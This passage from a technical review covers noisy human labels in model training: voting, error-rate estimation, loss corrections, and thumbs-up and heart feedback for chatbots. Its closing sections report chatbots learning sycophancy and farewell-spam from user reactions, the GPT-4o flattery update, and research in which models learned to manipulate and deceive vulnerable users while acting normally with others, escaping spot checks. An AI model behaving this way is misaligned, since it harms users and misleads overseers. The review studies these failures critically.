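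Test items are items with known answers that a team mixes into the ordinary work. They show who is guessing and which way each person errs. A few dozen are too few to estimate a person's accuracy precisely. Even someone who gets 80 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Someone with more expertise than the annotators has to provide the answer key.

Another remedy is to collect several labels per item and keep the most common one. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

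$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

With five annotators the figure is 94.2%. Voting helps less with real annotators. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five independent raters with the same starting accuracy would have reached about 90%. We would expect this gap if most people mislabel some sentences, because a vote can't correct an error that the majority makes.

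A team can reduce labeling by requesting extra labels only when the first ones conflict. Suppose it collects three labels per item and adds two more if they are not unanimous. Three identical labels already decide a vote of five, so the accuracy is still 94.2%, but the average number of labels per item falls from five to 3.96. This method never catches unanimous mistakes, which is a reason to also recheck a random sample of unanimous items.

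Jain and colleagues similarly used human labels where their AI fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 least confident cases. The majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3% of those 280. Using human labels for them and AI labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

For the robot that pushed a mug onto a coaster, asking about the images that looked most successful worked better than asking about the most uncertain ones. Uncertainty therefore isn't always the best guide to which items need another label.

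### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote counts every annotator equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate how often each person errs without knowing any correct answers. They developed it for patient records, where different doctors may record different answers from the same patient. For good-or-bad labels it works as follows:

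1. For each item, take the share of "good" labels as a first guess at the probability that it is truly good.
2. For each annotator, use those probabilities to estimate how often they say "good" about good items and about bad ones.
3. Average the probabilities to estimate what share of all items is good.
4. Recompute each item's probability from the estimates in steps 2 and 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

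Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. If $\pi_t$ is the share of items whose true label is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{t,k}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $t$, then

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $y_j$ is annotator $j$'s label. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example, restated here for good and bad answers. Only 20% of answers are good. Annotators 1 and 2 say "good", and annotator 3 says "bad".

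| | Says "good" about good answers | Says "good" about bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 75% | 40% |
| Annotator 2 | 65% | 30% |
| Annotator 3 | 90% | 20% |

The weight for "good" is $0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975$, and the weight for "bad" is $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.0768$. The probability that the answer is good is therefore 0.11, although two of the three annotators said it was. The probability is this low partly because good answers are rare. If half of all answers were good, it would be 0.34, and the answer would still more likely be bad.

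The method gives no weight to people who answer at random, because their labels are equally likely whatever the truth is. It can also learn from annotators with a strong bias, since a rare "bad" from someone who says "good" about nearly everything is informative. Advise, which weighs a trainer's "right" and "wrong" labels, is a similar but simpler method that uses one error rate that the designers supply.

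Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on a task in which annotators choose the meaning of a word in a sentence. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence from online workers, for less than half the cost of trained annotators. Trained annotators had often disagreed on some of the words, but the method still assigned a confident label to most sentences. The model estimates that confidence, so it is reliable only to the extent that the model's assumptions are correct.

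The main assumption of Dawid and Skene's method is that, for a given true label, annotators make mistakes independently of each other. Simulated annotators are usually designed to meet this assumption. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that, in a simulation with some deliberately misleading annotators, the method recovered six to seven percentage points more correct labels than a majority vote. Without those annotators, its advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

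When annotators share mistakes, the method can underrate the best annotator. Suppose the same fluent wrong answers fool three novices but not one expert. The first guess in step 1 matches the novices' labels, step 2 then lowers the expert's estimated accuracy, and later rounds reinforce the error. Trusted items help prevent this. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video clips, holds the correct labels of a trusted subset fixed and uses each annotator's record on that subset to set their initial error rates.

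The method also assumes that items fall into classes. In an analysis of AI judges, *AGORA* (2026) shows that the method has an error floor when quality varies continuously. A barely acceptable answer has no true "good" or "bad" label to recover.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the approach to comparisons of chatbot answers. They used three possible true labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. Its share of ties was 12.27% under simple averaging and 29.03% under this approach. In training, they dropped tied pairs and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed.

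They then trained two language models with three methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Across two datasets and three performance measures, 32 of 36 scores rose. In one setup, the win rate on a test of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate was 42.5% without the estimated error rates and 45.4% without the extra weighting, so most of the gain came from the estimates. Dropping the pairs that annotators said they were least sure about raised it to 45.2%, about half of the full gain, with much less work.

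The reliability estimates need careful interpretation. Some MultiPref annotators got very low scores mainly because they had labelled few items. The second dataset, drawn from HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label listed for each item as coming from one person, the second as coming from another, and so on.

### Correcting the loss

If designers know the flip rates, they can correct for them during training and keep every label. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with one whose average over the possible flips equals the loss on the true label. For a recorded "good" it is

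$$\tilde L(\text{good}) = \frac{(1-\rho_-)\,L(\text{good}) - \rho_+\,L(\text{bad})}{1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-}$$

and the formula for "bad" swaps the two labels and the two rates. Suppose the network predicts 0.9 and both flip rates are 20%. The ordinary losses are 0.11 for "good" and 2.30 for "bad", and the corrected ones are −0.63 and 3.03. If the behaviour is truly good, the annotator records "good" 80% of the time, and the average corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-0.63) + 0.2 \times 3.03 \approx 0.11$, the same as with a clean label.

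The correction exaggerates each label to offset flipped labels, which gives individual labels more influence and makes training less stable. As the sum of the two flip rates approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the method stops working. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, Natarajan and colleagues' methods still classified more than 88% of the test items correctly. Designers who don't know the flip rates can try several values and keep those that best predict held-out labels.

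*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same correction for training a language model directly on comparisons and suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. The estimates of 39% and 48% for two public datasets are far above that range.

A second kind of correction leaves the recorded label alone and changes the prediction. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, used it in Deep Policy Shaping, which extends Advise to tasks where the agent almost never sees the same state twice. A network estimates the probability $y$ that an action is optimal. If labels are correct with probability $C$, the loss for a "good" label is

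$$L = -\log\big[\,yC + (1-y)(1-C)\,\big]$$

With $y = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, the expression in brackets is again 0.74. The loss is 0.30 for a "good" label and 1.35 for a "bad" one. It can't exceed 1.61, however confident the network is, which limits the effect of any one wrong label. The agent combines these estimates with ordinary reinforcement learning as Advise does, but gives the labels less weight over time.

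Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to reach a target. A program provided the labels and flipped a fixed share of them at random. The table shows total reward over training, in millions, averaged over 100 randomly chosen settings. DQN is a standard algorithm that doesn't use labels, and DQN-TAMER combines it with TAMER's way of learning from labels.

| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | DQN |
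|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.76 | 14.20 | 13.55 |
| 75% | 14.14 | 13.63 | 13.55 |
| 60% | 13.33 | 12.71 | 13.55 |

The results for Deep Policy Shaping give only weak support for the corrected loss. The method had its clearest lead when every label was correct. At $C = 1$ its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, so this lead must come from other parts of the method. When 75% or 60% of the labels were correct, its lead over DQN-TAMER could have been due to chance. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer version by Wei and colleagues, reports that with tuned settings it did beat DQN-TAMER reliably at 75%, by 14.2%. However, the program told the agent the true value of $C$ each time, which a human trainer couldn't do.

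Both corrections assume that every item has the same flip rates. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate separate rates for each answer, for reward models trained on good-or-bad labels of single answers. They need a small set of labels that they can trust. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A network reads each answer and predicts its two flip rates.
2. A program uses those rates to turn each noisy label into an estimate of the true one.
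3. It compares the resulting dataset with the trusted labels by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets of points. A match is cheap when the answers are similar in content and their labels agree.
4. The network adjusts its predicted rates to make the match cheaper, and the cycle repeats.
5. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with Natarajan and colleagues' loss and the estimated rates.

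Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and flipped some of the others, at a rate that varied from answer to answer. The table shows $R^2$ on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
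| One flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| A rate for each answer, corrected prediction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| A rate for each answer, corrected loss | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On every dataset except HelpSteer, moving from one rate to separate rates helped more than introducing the single rate had. On HelpSteer, the two gains were similar in size. A language model trained with the better reward model also did better, scoring 0.794 on a safety test, compared with 0.665 without correction and 0.749 with the strongest rival method.

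A program produced all the label noise, and the trusted labels were a random sample of the same data. Real trusted labels would come from experts, who may see a different selection of answers. If fluent mistakes fool the experts as well as the original annotators, the method will estimate a flip rate near zero for the answers whose labels most need correcting.

### Learning from brain signals

Labels read from brain activity are an extreme case of noisy labels. When someone sees a machine make a mistake, their brain produces an error-related potential, which Poole and Lee (2021) describe in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* as a dip in voltage within about 300 milliseconds, followed by a peak within about half a second. Electrodes on the scalp can record it, so the person only has to watch. But the signal is faint, and a program has to separate it from other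 brain activity.

In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) used people's brain signals as feedback to train a simulated robot arm to carry a block around an obstacle. They first trained a classifier per person on about 600 recordings with known correct answers. The classifiers were only 55% to 73% accurate at distinguishing good moves from bad ones. Two techniques made the classifiers' labels usable.

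The first was to ask less often. A network predicted whether each move was good and kept a count of the evidence for "good", $e_g$, and for "bad", $e_b$. Its confidence was

$$c = \frac{e_g + e_b}{e_g + e_b + 2}$$

which is 0 with no evidence and 0.67 with a total of 4. The robot moved quickly while it was confident, and slowed down for a human reaction only when it was not. This saved labels for the area around the obstacle, and it kept wrong labels from spoiling moves that the robot had already learned.

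The second technique was a "purified" store of labels, which held only those that matched the network's own confident predictions. The network trained on both this store and the full set. In simulation, when 60% of all labels were correct, 80% of those in the store were. At that level, the policy learned from labels did 55% worse without selective questions and 23% worse without the store. When 70% of all labels were correct, 88% of those in the store were, and the drops were 43% and 40% respectively.

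The store works because random errors conflict with one another, while correct labels repeat. If someone consistently reacted to a harmless move as if it were a mistake, the network would learn that reaction and the store would keep it.

Six people then trained the arm with their own brain signals. For four of them, the label-trained policy was good enough to guide ordinary reinforcement learning, which then solved the task. For the other two, the classifier was right about 51% of the time, and no filter could extract a useful signal from its labels.

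### Help from AI before the label

Most remedies work on labels that people have already given, but another approach is to help annotators notice flaws before they label. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in 2024, did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone.

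Annotators who use AI assistance may copy the AI's mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, which would remove the benefit of having a human involved.

Jain and colleagues tested this on the sentences where their AI fact-checker was least confident. They gave separate groups of raters different parts of its output: search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts or a confidence score. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quoted evidence, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised overall accuracy to 73.3%, and no other kind of help raised it reliably.

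When raters saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on sentences it had misjudged (64.0% with evidence, 61.5% without). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85% correct when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than raters with no help when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

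In a later round with more practised raters, evidence alone no longer made a reliable difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. The original benefit may also have been partly luck, since it was one positive result among nine kinds of help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 difficult questions. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and made no reliable difference when it was wrong. When the AI's suggestion was incorrect, people adopted it 61% of the time.

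Collecting more labels doesn't help with errors of this kind. If three annotators each have a 61% chance of adopting an AI's wrong suggestion, the majority adopts it 66% of the time. A reward model trained on those votes learns the AI's mistake as if several people had confirmed it independently.

Financial incentives may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already labelled. Paying a bonus to the best performers did not improve accuracy. Annotators showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, which saved them work. Those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors pass.

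A practical compromise is to ask people for a label, show them the AI's evidence, then ask again and record both answers. Designers could then measure how often the evidence changes a right label to a wrong one, using test items on which they know the AI is mistaken.

### When disagreement is not an error

Majority votes and error-rate estimates both assume that each item has one true label. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on human feedback for language models and found that current practice often treats people's preferences as stable, universal and objective. They argue that almost every quality of a text is partly subjective. Their own review also involved some disagreement. Two of them applied the same written criteria to 70 papers and agreed on whether to include a paper 82% of the time.

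When annotators disagree about values, a majority vote discards the minority's view. Suppose 40% of annotators consistently find a certain joke offensive. A vote among many annotators will label it acceptable, and the reward model's training data won't show that anyone objected. Dawid and Skene's method also lowers the minority's estimated reliability, so their labels count for less on other items. Huang and colleagues say that their estimated preference is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one correct answer. But under their weighting, the language model still learns least from the pairs on which people disagree most.

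The simplest way to preserve disagreement between labelers is to train on every label separately. The reward model then predicts 0.6 for the joke. If the dataset also records who gave each label, designers can predict each group's reaction or train the policy to adapt to the user.

The reply is that a policy still needs one objective. It gives one answer at a time, and training has to raise or lower the probability of that answer. Suppose group X makes up 60% of users and group Y 40%:

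| | Approval in group X | Approval in group Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Answer 1 is better on average, but answer 2 is better under a rule that protects the less satisfied group. Collecting more data can't settle which rule to use. Adapting answers to each user avoids having to choose a rule for matters such as tone, but not when an answer affects other people, as with instructions for making a weapon.

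The reply shows that someone has to choose a rule, but it doesn't justify making that choice by a vote on each item. Anyone with only the majority labels can't apply the second rule, or even find out that the groups disagree. Keeping the separate labels takes up little storage, and designers can still reduce them to one number when they train the policy.

A dataset that keeps every label also keeps annotators' mistakes, which can look like minority views. Showing annotators the same item more than once helps to tell the two apart, since a person who holds a view will usually give the same label again. This check requires a record of which labels came from the same person, which HelpSteer2 does not include.

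## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for language models

Chatbot users normally see one answer to a prompt and can click a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart beneath it. Few products show a second answer, because generating it costs money and reading it takes effort. The clicks are therefore binary labels on single answers, each with its own prompt.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *KTO* that thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are more abundant than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. The labels also come from the product's users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

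Developers can train a classifier to predict whether a user will click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and use its score as the reward, as with any other binary label. Or they can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the clicks.

### The implicit reward

Direct training starts from the penalised objective, whose best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. Solving for the reward gives

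$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor for prompt $x$. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ that is still in training, the first term is called the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If training has made an answer 20 times as probable and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward is $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.30$. If training has made the answer one-twentieth as probable, the implicit reward is −0.30. Fitting the implicit reward to people's labels therefore changes the policy itself.

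Rafailov and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 for comparisons, in a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $Z(x)$ cancels out because both answers share a prompt. A thumbs-up has no second answer to subtract, so the program needs some other number to measure the implicit reward against. This number is called the reference point.

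### KTO and BCO

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With $z$ as the reference point, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\hat r - z)] & \text{thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(z - \hat r)] & \text{thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of label counts. In theory, $z$ is $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the reference model. If the policy makes liked answers more probable just by adopting a more cheerful tone in every answer, the divergence also rises and the loss hardly falls. To reduce the loss further, the policy has to learn what is specific to the liked answers.

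Measuring the divergence properly would require generating new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by 4.0 percentage points.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a good-or-bad classifier, with the implicit reward as its score:

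$$L_{\mathrm{BCO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\hat r - \delta) & \text{thumbs-up} \\ -\log \sigma(\delta - \hat r) & \text{thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $\delta$ lies halfway between the average implicit reward of the liked answers and that of the disliked ones. Jung and colleagues prove that, for a liked and a disliked answer to the same prompt, the two BCO losses add up to more than the DPO loss. Lowering the BCO loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, and placing $\delta$ at the midpoint tightens that bound. For example, if the liked answer has an implicit reward of −1 and the disliked one −3, the DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO losses add up to 1.36 if $\delta$ is 0 and 0.63 if it is −2.

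They also criticise KTO's rule that the reference point can't be negative. When a policy moves away from the reference model, its average implicit reward on the reference model's answers must fall below zero. A reference point that can't go below zero keeps the policy too close to where it started.

The two methods also handle surprising labels differently. The table shows how strongly each one raises the probability of a thumbs-up answer when $\lambda_D = 1$.

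| Implicit reward minus reference point | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first row, a user liked an answer that the policy has made much less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference point at zero, this could be a 400-token answer in which each token has become about 10% less probable. KTO barely updates the policy on this label, while BCO makes a large update to raise the answer's probability. The small update is better if the user misclicked, and the large one is better if the label is right and the policy has yet to learn from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's behaviour as a defence against noisy feedback, but acknowledge that it can stop the policy from learning from difficult examples.

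### When one label is much more common

Suppose users give nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. With equal weights, most of the training goes into making already popular answers more probable. The model wrote those answers itself, so it learns little about what to avoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le 1.5$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad labels. With $\lambda_D = 1$, each thumbs-down in the example gets a weight between 6 and 9. They suggest an even higher weight for tasks such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

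Their own test had the opposite imbalance, because they discarded 90% of the good answers and kept about one for every ten bad ones. They gave each remaining good answer a weight of 13.3, and Llama-7B trained this way still did better than the same model trained with DPO on the full data. Scarce thumbs-down labels could be harder, since a handful of complaints covers only a few of the ways an answer can fail, and a weight of nine also makes each misclick count nine times.

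An imbalance between likes and dislikes can also move the reference point. If nine liked answers have an average implicit reward of 0.2 and one disliked answer has −1.0, the midpoint between the groups is −0.4, but the average of all ten is 0.08. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that an average over each mixed batch drifts toward the more common label. They keep a separate running average for each label and take the midpoint of the two.

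### How direct training compares with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO by splitting existing comparisons into single answers, labelling each preferred answer good and each rejected one bad. KTO was competitive with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K, one model reached 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO.

Splitting pairs still leaves two answers per prompt, but real user feedback seldom covers both. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore also trained a model with KTO on only one answer per prompt. A judge preferred this model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases, compared with 60.0% for DPO, even though KTO used 72% less data. The margins of error, about 3.6 points each way, overlap.

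Jung and colleagues got less favourable results for KTO. On two comparison datasets, KTO generally did worse than DPO, while BCO did about as well. They then converted the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 into binary labels, counting a 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. On this data, BCO beat DPO for all four language models, but KTO beat DPO only for the smaller ones.

The training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues used the same settings for every method except the number of passes through the data, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues say KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times DPO's. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's rate in their main experiments, and KTO still did well. The two groups also disagree about the shape of the loss. Replacing KTO's loss with a logarithmic one like BCO's lowered the GSM8K score by 11.0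 points, though that test kept KTO's reference point.

None of these experiments used real clicks. Their labels came from datasets in which every answer had been judged, so the experiments show that the losses work on binary labels but don't show who clicks or why.

### Learning one person's style

Ma and colleagues apply the same losses to personalisation. They label a user's own past writing as good and other people's writing as bad, so nobody has to click anything. But other people's writing also has many qualities the user would like, such as correct grammar and a suitable format for a review, and labelling all of it as bad trains the model to avoid them.

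Their correction comes from a branch of machine learning that works with positive and unlabelled examples. Let $N_{\text{own}}$ be the average loss when the user's own texts count as bad, and $N_{\text{others}}$ the same for other people's texts. If a share $\alpha$ of the other texts resembles the user's, the loss on the texts that really differ is

$$N_{\text{different}} = \frac{N_{\text{others}} - \alpha N_{\text{own}}}{1-\alpha}$$

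With $\alpha = 0.4$, $N_{\text{others}} = 0.9$ and $N_{\text{own}} = 1.5$, this gives 0.5. Training uses this corrected loss, with a floor of zero. Before training, a classifier estimates $\alpha$ from how easily it can tell the user's texts from everyone else's.

The table shows how far the words in each model's output overlapped with what the user had actually written (1 is a perfect match).

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | Corrected method |
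|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Titles of scholarly papers | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

Measured by overlap with a person's past writing, KTO and BCO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on every task, while the corrected method did better. However, this overlap measures imitation, and someone who writes rambling reviews might prefer a chatbot that doesn't ramble.

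### What a click leaves out

A user clicks only if they like the answer and also bother to say so. The probability of a thumbs-up is therefore

$$P(\text{click} \mid x,y) = P(\text{like} \mid x,y) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{like}, x, y)$$

Suppose 90% of users like a plain, useful answer, and one in a thousand of those users clicks thumbs-up. A warmer but less useful answer pleases 70% of users, and two in a thousand of those click thumbs-up. The click rates are 0.09% and 0.14%, so a reward model that predicts clicks perfectly scores the less useful answer higher. Random label flips, by contrast, don't change the order of the two answers.

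The second factor does no such harm if it depends only on the prompt. If people click more often in friendly chats than when debugging code, the scores of all answers to a given prompt change by the same proportion, so the best answer still scores highest. But the reward model may then learn mostly to recognise friendly chats, because that alone predicts clicks well.

Engineers at Meta found this and other problems in click data from chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe four:

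| What happens in the data | What a click model can learn |
|---|---|
| Users skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and click on the final answer | to prefer long answers to useful questions |
| Users often click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common | to reward flattery and farewells |
| The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varies between kinds of conversation | to recognise the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer |
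| The user's mood in earlier turns carries over into the click | to score the earlier conversation instead of the latest answer |

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down after seeing the final answer are like the Bowling trainers, who waited to see how many pins fell. In both cases, a step that made the good outcome possible gets no credit. The relative importance of the four problems is unknown because Nie and colleagues give no figures for them.

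A thumbs-down is just as hard to interpret. The user may have found an error, disliked a correct but unwelcome fact, or objected to a justified refusal. Han and colleagues found that their model of users' reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely react positively to being refused. They tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly.

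### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues provide the most detailed public account of training on users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about one answer in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would come back. When a user's share of hearted answers on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may give more hearts.

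The researchers trained a classifier on a million answers to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, treating every answer without one as a negative example. They oversampled the hearted answers until they made up 10% of the data. Oversampling multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111, so an answer the classifier scores at 0.5 would receive a heart about 0.9% of the time.

To check the classifier, the researchers averaged its scores over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on hearts. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on comparisons by expert annotators. Each version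 answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million answers. The 95% confidence interval for this increase is 19% to 37%, and for the smaller gain it is 0.7% to 19%. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than these intervals show, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may send many.

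The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not tried to leave.

Answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a chat. The policy learned to produce the farewell without the satisfying conversation that usually comes before it. But most of the 28% increase in hearts must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The share of answers with a farewell rose by two percentage points, and even at twice the usual rate of hearts, that would raise the overall rate by only about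 2%.

In the drawer experiments, the reward model gave high scores to failures. Here, the reward model correctly predicted that hearts would increase. The problem was what hearts measure, so a more accurate classifier would not have fixed it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Sycophancy is the usual term for this tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgement.

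In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training and had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later post, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on these clicks. It describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal.

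The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" in combination. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes the problem to the clicks more firmly than OpenAI's wording supports. To measure the clicks' effect, OpenAI would need to compare two models that differ only in the click signal, as Meta did with hearts, but its explanation includes no such comparison.

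According to the DeepLearning.AI article, testers were asked to check the model's tone and style before release, but they weren't asked to look for sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but users in live tests liked it, and OpenAI released it. A live test of what users like can't correct a reward that also measures what users like, because a flattering model will score well on both if people enjoy flattery.

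### Flattery and manipulation as learned strategies

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can favor flattery even when every user rates sincerely. Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans. Of the users who click, 50% give a thumbs-up to an honest list of weaknesses and 70% give one to enthusiastic praise. Many of those who liked the praise would give it the same label if asked again the next day. They might change their minds after the business failed, but their ratings would already be in the training data.

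In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else.

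Training on user approval can reward manipulation even if it works on only a small minority of users. Suppose ordinary answers get 50% approval, and manipulation raises this to 90% among the vulnerable 2% of users but lowers it to 10% among the rest. Manipulating everybody would lower average approval to about 12%, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it to 50.8%. Training therefore favors a policy that identifies these users from what they write and manipulates only them. The 0.8-point increase is too small to attract attention, and someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of not seeing a single vulnerable user.

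Williams and colleagues tried continuing safety training and using another language model to filter out problematic answers during training. These defences helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

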